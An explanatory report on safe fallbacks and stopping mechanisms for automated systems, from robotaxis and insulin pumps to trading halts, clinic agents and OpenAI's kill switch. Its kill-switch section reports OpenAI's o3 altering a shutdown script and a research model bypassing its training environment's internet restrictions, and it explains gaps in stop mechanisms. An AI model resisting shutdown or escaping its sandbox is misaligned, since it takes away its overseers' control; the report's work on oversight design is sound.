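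Robotaxis carry spare equipment for their most important functions. A car that has lost its only forward sensor can brake in a straight line but cannot safely change lanes. A car whose only power supply fails may lose its computer, steering motor and electronic brakes at once.

A spare helps much less if one event can disable both units. If a main power supply and its spare each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any trip, and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10 billion. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared compartment, both fail on about one trip in a million. The robotaxi company Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). At that rate, independent supplies would fail together about once every 385 years, and supplies with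 the shared weakness about once every two weeks.

This problem is worse in software, because two copies of a program make the same mistake on the same input. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that shared faults are common in components that use machine learning, and recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. For example, radar can detect a truck that a camera has missed in low sun.

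### When stopping is dangerous

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over while she was trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to The San Francisco Standard's *Noisy robotaxis keep getting stuck on this posh street, enraging locals* (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had misrepresented the facts.

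Cruise's car was already in the safest state available when it stopped, and the fallback then made it pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but the software had not detected that a person was under the car. When the software cannot rule that out, the car should stay where it is, since blocking a lane for a few minutes is far less serious than dragging someone. Cruise later recalled 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after such crashes. Keeping the car still also gives a person time to look at the scene before it moves.

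On 16 November 2026, a Waymo car in San Diego stopped on the trolley tracks at the County Center–Little Italy station as the crossing gates came down, so staying still was dangerous. According to the Bosnian news site Mondo, which relayed a local television report, two passengers got out when they saw the gates falling. The empty car then reversed through a gate, breaking the gate and its rear window. The video described in SicurAUTO's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello* shows the car hesitating between the lowered gates before it reverses, and a train passing soon afterwards. Nobody was hurt.

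Reversing through the gate was the right choice, because a broken gate is far less serious than a collision with a train. The car's mistake was stopping on the tracks earlier. The transit agency is investigating why it stopped there, and KPBS reports that Waymo did not answer questions about it. Whatever the cause, a car approaching a level crossing should check that there is room on the far side before it reaches the first rail, because after that point stopping is no longer a safe fallback and the car needs a way out that will stay open.

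An incident at a Texas railway crossing shows how hard it can be to stop safely. On 7 March 2026, warning lights began to flash as an empty Waymo car approached. Waymo said the car could not stop before the barrier without braking so hard that the vehicle behind might hit it. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026) reports that the car instead stopped beyond the barrier, more than 2.5 metres from the tracks, and the train passed safely. A monitor designed only to avoid the train would have braked harder and perhaps caused a different crash.

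A stop that is safe for passengers can also harm others. In September 2024 a Waymo car stalled during a U-turn in San Francisco and held up Vice President Kamala Harris's motorcade until a police officer drove the car away, according to The San Francisco Standard's *A stalled Waymo brought Kamala Harris’ motorcade to a halt in SF* (2024). The car would have blocked an ambulance too. The harm grows if many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did during a power cut in the city.

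### Narrowing the operating domain

An operator can also avoid dangerous situations by keeping the system out of places where they might arise. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) defines the operating domain as the conditions in which a system is specifically designed to function, such as certain areas, times of day, weather or types of road. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) require a manufacturer to declare this domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. If a weakness emerges, the operator can shrink the domain and keep the rest of the service running.

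Waymo switched to a safe state several times in 2026, after its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo describes the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describe the autumn incidents, based on the later recall documents.

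| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, updates 3,871 cars from 16 June and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
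| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stops using freeways nationwide |

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles for the 11 autumn incidents. None caused a collision or an injury, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The incidents were also rare compared with the number of Waymo trips. But people work on foot in closed lanes, and a single collision at freeway speed could kill several of them.

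The June update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, prioritise those zones over other freeway hazards, and slow the cars down when they might be in one. Waymo had found that the software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. Slowing down helps only if the car suspects it is in a construction zone. The November update left the cars on the freeways, where they still had to recognise closed lanes. Three days later, three cars failed to recognise one.

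Keeping cars off freeways altogether is more dependable than keeping them out of closed lanes. A car can identify a freeway from its map, but to detect a closed lane it has to interpret cones, signs or flashing lights. A limit on the operating domain works best when the system can reliably detect whether it is within that limit.

Waymo had similar trouble with flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Because weather moves, a car that is inside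 its domain when a trip starts may be outside it ten minutes later and then need a safe way to end the trip.

The California DMV's order barring Waymo from driverless driving on freeways took effect on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that this driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV also cited a Waymo car that appeared to try to get round highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. According to CBS News, the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, including how its cars respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then, Waymo can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars continue to serve surface streets.

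These restrictions are among the clearer cases of people changing what an automated system does. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars in May, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police while the car sped up. He noticed what the software had missed, but only Waymo or a regulator could take the whole fleet off the freeways. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the seven entries in May. That was too late for those seven cars, but because nobody had yet been hurt, it was still in time for the rest of the fleet. Waymo also put the cars back on freeways in June, with a fix that later failed.

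Under California's new rules, emergency services can also restrict where autonomous vehicles operate by telling a company to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. That is soon enough to keep most cars away from a burning building, but not to stop a car that is about to drive over a fire hose.

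Narrowing the domain has drawbacks. Trips that would have used a freeway now take longer and pass more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Surface streets also have their own hazards. On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another for cars that did not respond properly to people directing traffic. That recall followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of a police officer whose directions it had been following. Waymo had finished updating its software to address that problem on 6 November.

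### Falling back to a preset dose of insulin

Automated insulin delivery has one of the better-developed fallbacks in medicine. It serves people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts how fast a pump delivers insulin. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death within hours, while too little for long enough causes ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. This means that neither delivering a full dose nor stopping the pump is always safe.

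An automated insulin system has a different fallback for each danger. If the glucose sensor stops sending readings for a while, typically about 20 minutes, common pumps return to background rates that are preset or capped at a safe level. The patient's doctor has usually helped choose the preset rates, and patients used pumps with such rates long before automation. If the algorithm predicts that glucose will fall too low, it suspends the insulin, but some pumps automatically resume it within two hours because a longer suspension could also do harm. Preset dosing is what Stolte and colleagues call fail-degraded, because treatment continues with less precise control.

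A lost sensor signal is easier to handle than a wrong one. Suppose a patient's preset insulin rate is 0.8 units an hour, and each unit lowers their glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre. A sensor that reads too high leads the algorithm to deliver 2 units an hour. After one hour the patient has received 1.2 units too many, which will eventually lower their glucose by 60, enough to take them from a healthy 110 to a dangerous 50. Nothing triggers the fallback to the preset rate, because readings are still arriving. The remaining protections are caps on the rate, a finger-prick test, and a patient who recognises the symptoms.

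### When a clinic's agent stops

A language-model agent in a clinic may handle prescription renewals, patients' messages and changes of medication. If it stops, the consequences depend on which task it was doing and how far it had got. Suppose a doctor asks the agent to move a patient from warfarin, which prevents blood clots, to a newer drug with the same purpose. If the agent cancels the warfarin and then stops, the patient has no protection against a stroke. If it orders the new drug first and then stops, the patient may take both and bleed. The agent can therefore stop safely before or after the change, but not halfway through.

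Software engineers deal with this problem by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. A clinic could do the same by having the agent prepare both changes and submit them together. This works inside one records system but may fail if the cancellation goes to one pharmacy and the new order to another.

A clinic can still define a fallback for each kind of task:

| Where the agent stops | If nobody acts | Possible fallback |
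|---|---|---|
| Before renewing a blood-pressure drug, with three weeks of tablets left | No harm for three weeks | Leave the request in the queue |
| Before renewing a drug that prevents clots, with one day of tablets left | The risk of a stroke rises within days | Alert a doctor the same day, with a short supply as a stopgap |
| Before passing on a message about chest pain | A heart attack may go untreated | Alert a nurse at once and tell the patient to call an ambulance |
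| Halfway through a change of medication | The patient may take both drugs or neither | Restore the old prescription and call the doctor |

The simple program that applies these fallbacks must run separately from the agent. If the agent has to send the alert, no alert will go out when the agent fails. The program also needs the number of tablets the patient has left and the subject of the message. The tablet count is in the record, but recognising an urgent message takes some judgement. A search for phrases such as "chest pain" will miss a patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on them.

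### Why general-purpose agents often lack a safe state

A general-purpose agent can take on tasks that nobody listed when it was built or installed, so nobody has decided what should happen if it stops halfway through them. *Regulating AI Agents* finds a related gap in the European Union's AI Act, which is based on the unstated assumptions that people can set meaningful bounds on a system when they deploy it and that its risks then stay fairly stable. The developer of a general-purpose agent does not know whether a customer will use it to book meetings or to manage patients' medication, and a pause that is safe when booking meetings may be dangerous when managing medication.

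The methods that work for cars are also difficult to apply to office agents. A braking monitor needs a few numbers, such as speed and distance, and uses physics to predict the outcome. An office agent's state includes half-edited records, emails it has already sent and whatever people are doing in response, and no formula can calculate from these when it must stop to avoid harm. A verified backup is just as hard to find. A simple program can brake a car or deliver insulin at a preset rate, but it can't take over a half-finished negotiation with a supplier. Even if the owner halts a trading program, its investments may continue to lose money.

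An agent may also fail to notice that it needs a fallback. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Results improved considerably in a later trial with better models and oversight tools, but the same system lost more than $1,000 in a newspaper's office. A rule telling the agent to stop when it couldn't handle a task would have helped little in the first trial, so something outside the agent, such as a limit on losses, has to trigger the fallback.

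Organisations can make fallbacks easier to plan by narrowing what the agent does. An agent that only renews prescriptions has few points at which it might stop, and a clinic can work out a fallback for each. The organisation gives up some of the flexibility of a general-purpose agent, much as Waymo gave up freeway trips.

For most of these agents the backup is a person, and that person needs enough time to do the work. Suppose a clinic's renewal agent fails at four in the afternoon, leaving 150 cases that need an answer by six. The clinic can recover if:

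*urgent cases ≤ staff × cases per hour × hours left*

At three minutes a case, each person can handle 20 cases an hour, or 40 by six o'clock. Four people can handle 160, which is just enough. If the clinic has cut its staff to one since installing the agent, 110 patients will not get an answer in time, even if that person starts immediately.

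## Stopping agents and markets, and repairing the damage

The clinic's agent in that example stopped by itself, but some agents carry on when they should not, and somebody has to stop them. A kill switch halts an agent or a group of agents at once, usually on a person's order. A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity, such as a fall in prices, crosses a threshold.

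How much harm a stop prevents depends on how long the agent keeps working after the first warning:

*instructions sent after the warning = rate × (time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)*

An agent that makes one payment a second will make 35 more payments if its stop switch takes 35 seconds to work. If its owner first spends ten minutes deciding whether to stop it, the agent will make 635 more, and a faster switch could prevent at most 35 of them.

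### Stopping one agent

OpenAI's *Control Room*, released in November 2026, describes a central system for stopping the models the company runs in its own research. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Either a researcher or a monitoring program can give the order.

Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets an identification number from Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, and that software checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, Control Room answers that it does not. A job can keep using an old permission for up to 35 seconds because the software reuses recent answers stored in a cache instead of checking every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

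The stop works even if the job ignores it, which matters because an agent may interfere with a shutdown that runs through its own software. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes altered a script meant to shut it down, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown.

If Control Room fails, every job loses its permission. That is a good fail-safe for research, where a pause mainly causes delay. In a hospital, the same design would stop all the agents at once, including those whose tasks are dangerous to interrupt.

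OpenAI built the system after a run took far longer than 35 seconds to stop. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September a research model bypassed the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which left people confused about whether it should have been stopped at all.

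A deadline can settle that kind of confusion. OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, under an August policy described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The agent therefore stops if nobody responds. Combined with Control Room, such a rule would limit a flagged run to just over half an hour. That is much better than two and a half hours, but a fast agent could still do a lot of damage in that time.

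Stopping the model does not necessarily stop everything around it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program may keep running after it loses access to the model. Suppose the furniture maker's payment agent has written a script that pays a list of invoices one by one. The script no longer needs the model, so it will keep paying invoices after the model stops. To stop the script, someone has to cut its connection to the bank or cancel the credentials it uses.

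The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on securing AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several AI models had acted outside their instructions. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that it advises organisations to ensure they can always "pull the plug" immediately. Stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, so they should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and break its connection to the model. The NCSC wants a named person or group to be responsible for each agent's activity. It also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are around to intervene, and moving to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective.

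### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program was ordinary trading software, not an AI agent, but it acted by itself, faster than people could follow. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

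Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. On that server, a setting meant for the new software activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split each customer's order into smaller ones. It no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market, which led to more than four million trades.

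From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the order router and an error involving the old function. Someone who read and understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block orders or set off an alarm, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. At the average rate of roughly $2.5 million a second, the position would have passed the limit within the first second.

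Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the old function then started on those servers too.

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, an earlier stop would have saved most of it:

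| Stop after | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million |

The savings would probably have been larger, because Knight probably lost money faster as time went on. Its own trades moved prices against it, and a bigger position is more expensive to close. If the loss grew with the square of the time, for example, a stop after 20 minutes would have limited the loss to about $91 million.

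Staff who suspect a fault often want to diagnose it before they stop anything, because a needless stop annoys customers and someone will have to explain it. The cost of that caution is easy to estimate:

*expected cost of waiting = chance that the fault is real × loss per minute × minutes of waiting*

Even if Knight's staff had thought there was only a 20% chance of a serious fault, five minutes of diagnosis would have had an expected cost of about $10 million. They could not have known the loss per minute that morning, but a firm can estimate the worst plausible rate in advance and write a rule for when staff must disconnect before investigating. Knight's staff were able to disconnect the router and eventually did, but such a rule would have let them do it before they understood the problem.

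### The kill function in EU trading rules

The European Union requires firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch. Under Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), which has applied since 2018, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges and other trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without cancelling everything.

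RTS 6 lets the firm decide when to use the kill function. Compliance staff must have access to it or be able to reach, at any time, someone who does. This gives people who do not trade for a living a way to stop trading. Automatic monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it, but the rule sets no deadline for a person to respond.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because most of the damage came from orders that were executed almost at once, and the faulty server would have replaced any cancelled orders with new ones. The firm also has to shut down the program that produces the orders. RTS 6 separately requires firms to be able to do this without disrupting the market.

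Neither measure closes the positions the firm already holds. When Knight's orders stopped, it still held positions worth $6.65 billion in 154 stocks. If the shares it had bought had then fallen by 1% and the shares it had sold had risen by 1%, it would have lost another $66.5 million without trading again.

### Pausing a whole market

A kill switch at one firm makes little difference if many firms are selling at the same time, so American exchanges have circuit breakers that stop trading for everyone. They introduced these market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987 and added price bands for individual stocks after the "flash crash" of May 2010. The market-wide breakers stop trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls by a set amount from the previous day's close.

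| Trigger | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A stock stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock | Five minutes, sometimes longer |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% | Trading in all US stocks | 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 13% | Trading in all US stocks | Another 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading in all US stocks | The rest of the day |

A stock's price band moves with its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies it extends 5% either way, so if the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. The band blocks extreme prices immediately, and trading pauses only if the pressure continues. The 7% and 13% breakers do not apply after 3:25 p.m. because the market closes at 4:00.

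These breakers trip automatically, which removes the hesitation that cost Knight so much. People use the pause to find out what has happened, change their programs' instructions and look for bargains. Meanwhile, the trading programs keep running and can prepare orders for the reopening. Markets in foreign shares, currencies and cryptocurrencies also stay open.

### Whether halts calm markets

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is probably the best evidence that a halt can help. US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In their joint report, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission describe an automatic five-second pause in trading of the main S&P 500 futures contract. Selling pressure eased during the pause, and the contract's price began to recover when trading resumed. Many individual stocks had no such pause and kept falling for several more minutes,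 and a few traded at one cent. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but the comparison isn't a clean experiment because futures and shares trade differently.

A threshold can also speed up selling before the market reaches it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6% and an investor plans to sell this afternoon. A halt at 7% might stop her from selling then, so she sells now, which pushes the market closer to the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a market-wide breaker can make prices more volatile and make a market near the threshold more likely to reach it.

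China seems to have experienced this in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the day the breaker took effect. It hit both again on 7 January, reaching the second within minutes of reopening. The authorities then suspended the breaker, after four days of trading. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who couldn't sell before the pause had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. In the US, the first two thresholds are six percentage points apart, which should weaken that incentive.

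The American circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, each time at the 7% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the S&P 500 still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, and nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halts.

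Pausing individual stocks can leave traders unable to work out what funds holding those stocks are worth. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. Some of the funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly for this reason. A partial halt may therefore be harder than a complete one for AI agents that rely on current prices.

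### When trading agents sell together

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden considered what might happen if AI agents did much of the trading. She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned about herding, in which many agents respond in a similar way to the same trigger and could greatly worsen a market fall.

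Prices can fall further when agents follow similar selling rules. Suppose ten agents hold the same stock, and each agent's sale lowers the price by one percentage point. If the first agent sells after a fall of 2%, the second after 4%, the third after 6% and so on, bad news that lowers the price by 2% triggers only one sale, and the fall stops at 3%. If all ten agents sell after a fall of 2%, the same news triggers ten sales and a total fall of 12%.

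Every agent in this example does what its owner wants and stays within its limits, so no firm has a reason to use its kill switch. Only someone who can see the whole market can detect the problem. Breeden therefore argued that regulators need to ask whether each firm uses its models well and also whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do. She raised the possibility of safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

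Breeden presented the market-wide kill switch as a research question, not a proposal. If it stopped only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them. The switch might also remove buyers. During the flash crash, many automated traders withdrew from the market, and prices fell further because so few buyers were left. Halting all trading would avoid that problem, but existing circuit breakers already do this. When the market reopens, the ten agents will start selling again unless their owners have changed their instructions during the pause.

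The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a study of how agents based on language models behave in a simulated market. The aim is to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden did not report any findings from it.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee gave language models a trading task that other researchers had given to people. Each trader receives some private information about an asset, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their private information than people had, and followed the crowd less. But when the instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit, they could be led to herd when following others was the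 profitable choice.

This result only partly addresses Breeden's concern. The experiment tested whether agents copy one another when each has different information. Agents that use the same model and read the same news could all sell at once without copying one another.

### What remains after the agent stops

Stopping an agent does not cancel the instructions it has already sent. Once a payment order reaches the bank, the bank will process it whether or not the agent is still running. The same is true of a prescription at a pharmacy or an order at a supplier.

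Suppose the furniture maker discovers that its agent has been paying forged invoices, and stops it at eleven in the morning. The agent has approved 40 payments of $5,000 each, $200,000 in total:

- Twenty are waiting in the company's own queue for release at five o'clock. An employee can delete them and save $100,000.
- Twelve are with the bank, which has not processed them yet. The bank may be able to cancel them if the company calls in time, so another $60,000 depends on a phone call.
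- Eight went out as instant payments. The money has arrived, and the company has to ask for the remaining $40,000 back.

After a stop, the most urgent job is to list the instructions the agent has sent and sort them by how soon each becomes final. Faster payment systems leave less time for this. In the euro area, an instant payment must reach the recipient within ten seconds, so a payment sent just before a stop order could be final before a 35-second stop takes effect.

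Cutting an agent's connection can also leave it unclear whether an instruction arrived. If the agent sent a payment and lost its connection before the bank replied, its log will show an attempt but no result. An employee who assumes the payment failed and resends it may pay twice. Payment software can prevent this by giving each instruction a unique reference, so that the bank ignores a second instruction with the same reference. Without these references, someone has to check the bank's records before resending a payment.

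### Reversing the agent's actions

When an action can't be erased, a system can offset it with a new action, called a compensating transaction. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed the idea for databases in *Sagas* (1987). A designer breaks a long task into steps and prepares a compensating action for each. If the task fails partway through, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

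Suppose an agent orders timber, books a lorry to collect it and pays a deposit, and the company then finds that the agent ordered the wrong timber. Working backwards, the company asks for the deposit back, then cancels the lorry and the order. This may not undo everything, because the haulier may charge a cancellation fee and the supplier may already have cut the timber to size. Knight had to compensate for its unwanted trades by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold, at whatever prices the market offered. No transaction can compensate for the wrong tablets once a patient has swallowed them, so the clinic has to contact the patient and treat the effects.

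Rollback means restoring a system to an earlier saved version. It works well for records that an organisation controls, but it also erases correct changes made since the version was saved. Suppose a clinic saves a copy of its records at 8 a.m., an agent starts entering wrong doses at 10 a.m., and somebody stops it at 11 a.m. Restoring the saved copy removes the wrong doses, but also everything doctors and nurses have entered since 8 a.m., which might include a newly discovered allergy.

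The clinic could instead reverse only the agent's changes, if it can tell from its records which changes those were. This is a practical reason for two other NCSC recommendations that Turner reports, which are that each agent should have its own identity and that logs should be impossible to alter where feasible. Even then, a doctor may have acted on a wrong entry before anyone corrected it. If the agent recorded too low a dose and the doctor raised it, the clinic has to review the doctor's decision as well as the agent's entry.

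An older version is not always safer. Knight's attempted repair was in effect a rollback, and it spread the fault because the fault was in the older software. Before a rollback, staff should at least stop the system from acting on the outside world, so that a mistaken diagnosis does not add to the losses, which at Knight ran at $10 million a minute.

Organisations can make recovery easier by choosing carefully what an agent may do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong before they rely on agents. A passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. The furniture maker, for example, might hold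 every payment until five o'clock instead of paying instantly.

### Working without the agent

While an organisation repairs the damage, its employees still need to pay suppliers and renew prescriptions without the agent, and possibly without the computer system it was using. The NCSC gave advice on this in 2025, after cyberattacks halted production and disrupted supplies at several large British companies. Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* (2025) reports that the NCSC recommended storing response plans offline and preparing to keep records by hand and reach people by telephone if email failed.

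For the furniture maker, a useful manual backup might consist of only a daily printed list of the payments due that week, the bank's telephone number, and two employees with authority to approve transfers. The list should come from the accounting system and not from the agent, because an agent that has been paying forged invoices would include them. The company also has to try the procedure occasionally, since an employee who has never made a payment without the agent may not know which documents the bank requires.

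A large bank cannot process millions of payments by hand. Breeden asked whether regulated firms need better ways to recover their most important systems, such as a completely separate backup or the ability to rebuild a compromised system quickly on machines with nothing installed. Another possibility is for one institution to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022. She left these questions open.

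Such preparations also affect whether anyone will use the kill switch. If stopping the payment agent means that 80 employees go unpaid on Friday, a manager who sees a worrying alert on Thursday afternoon will be tempted to wait for more evidence. The manager can stop the agent right away if two colleagues can run the payroll from a printed list, because employees will still be paid even if the alert was a false alarm.

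## Human approval of individual decisions

An AI system proposes an action, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. For example, a payment may be held until someone approves it, or a clinic may require a doctor to sign every prescription renewal. The reviewer checks the proposal against other evidence, such as the patient's record or a phone call to the supplier, and then approves, corrects or rejects it. Reviewers miss some errors and sometimes change correct proposals.

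### What a review adds

A short formula covers both kinds of mistake:

*errors left after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f*

Here *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The table shows the result for a reviewer who catches half of the errors and makes one in a hundred correct outputs wrong.

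| AI's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.95% | 3.45% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.98% | 1.98% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.99% | 1.49% |

This reviewer removes about four in ten errors from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the same review removes almost no errors overall, and at 1% it adds more than it removes. Review reduces errors only if *p × d* (the rate of errors corrected) is greater than *(1 − p) × f* (the rate of errors introduced). An organisation that keeps the same reviewer while its AI improves may therefore pass the point where review helps, with no sign of this in its daily routine.

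The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. A doctor who stops one fatal dose and needlessly delays ten blood-pressure renewals has done more good than harm. A clinic can allow for this by applying the formula separately to dangerous and minor errors. The clinic still needs values for *d* and *f*, and these vary with the reviewer, the task and what the screen shows.

### When the AI is wrong

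Much of the evidence on *d* comes from medicine, where researchers deliberately show doctors incorrect AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. It was right on all ten practice images and wrong on 12 of the 40 that followed. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

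Nobody in that experiment read the images without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping readers. In a study of 223 health professionals that did include such a baseline, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026).

An AI can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements as they read mammograms. They typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. In those cases they also looked at the images less closely.

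People may defer to advice in general, not just advice from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy under either label, so a second human opinion can also mislead a reviewer.

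More recent trials use language models, which produce explanations in fluent prose. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

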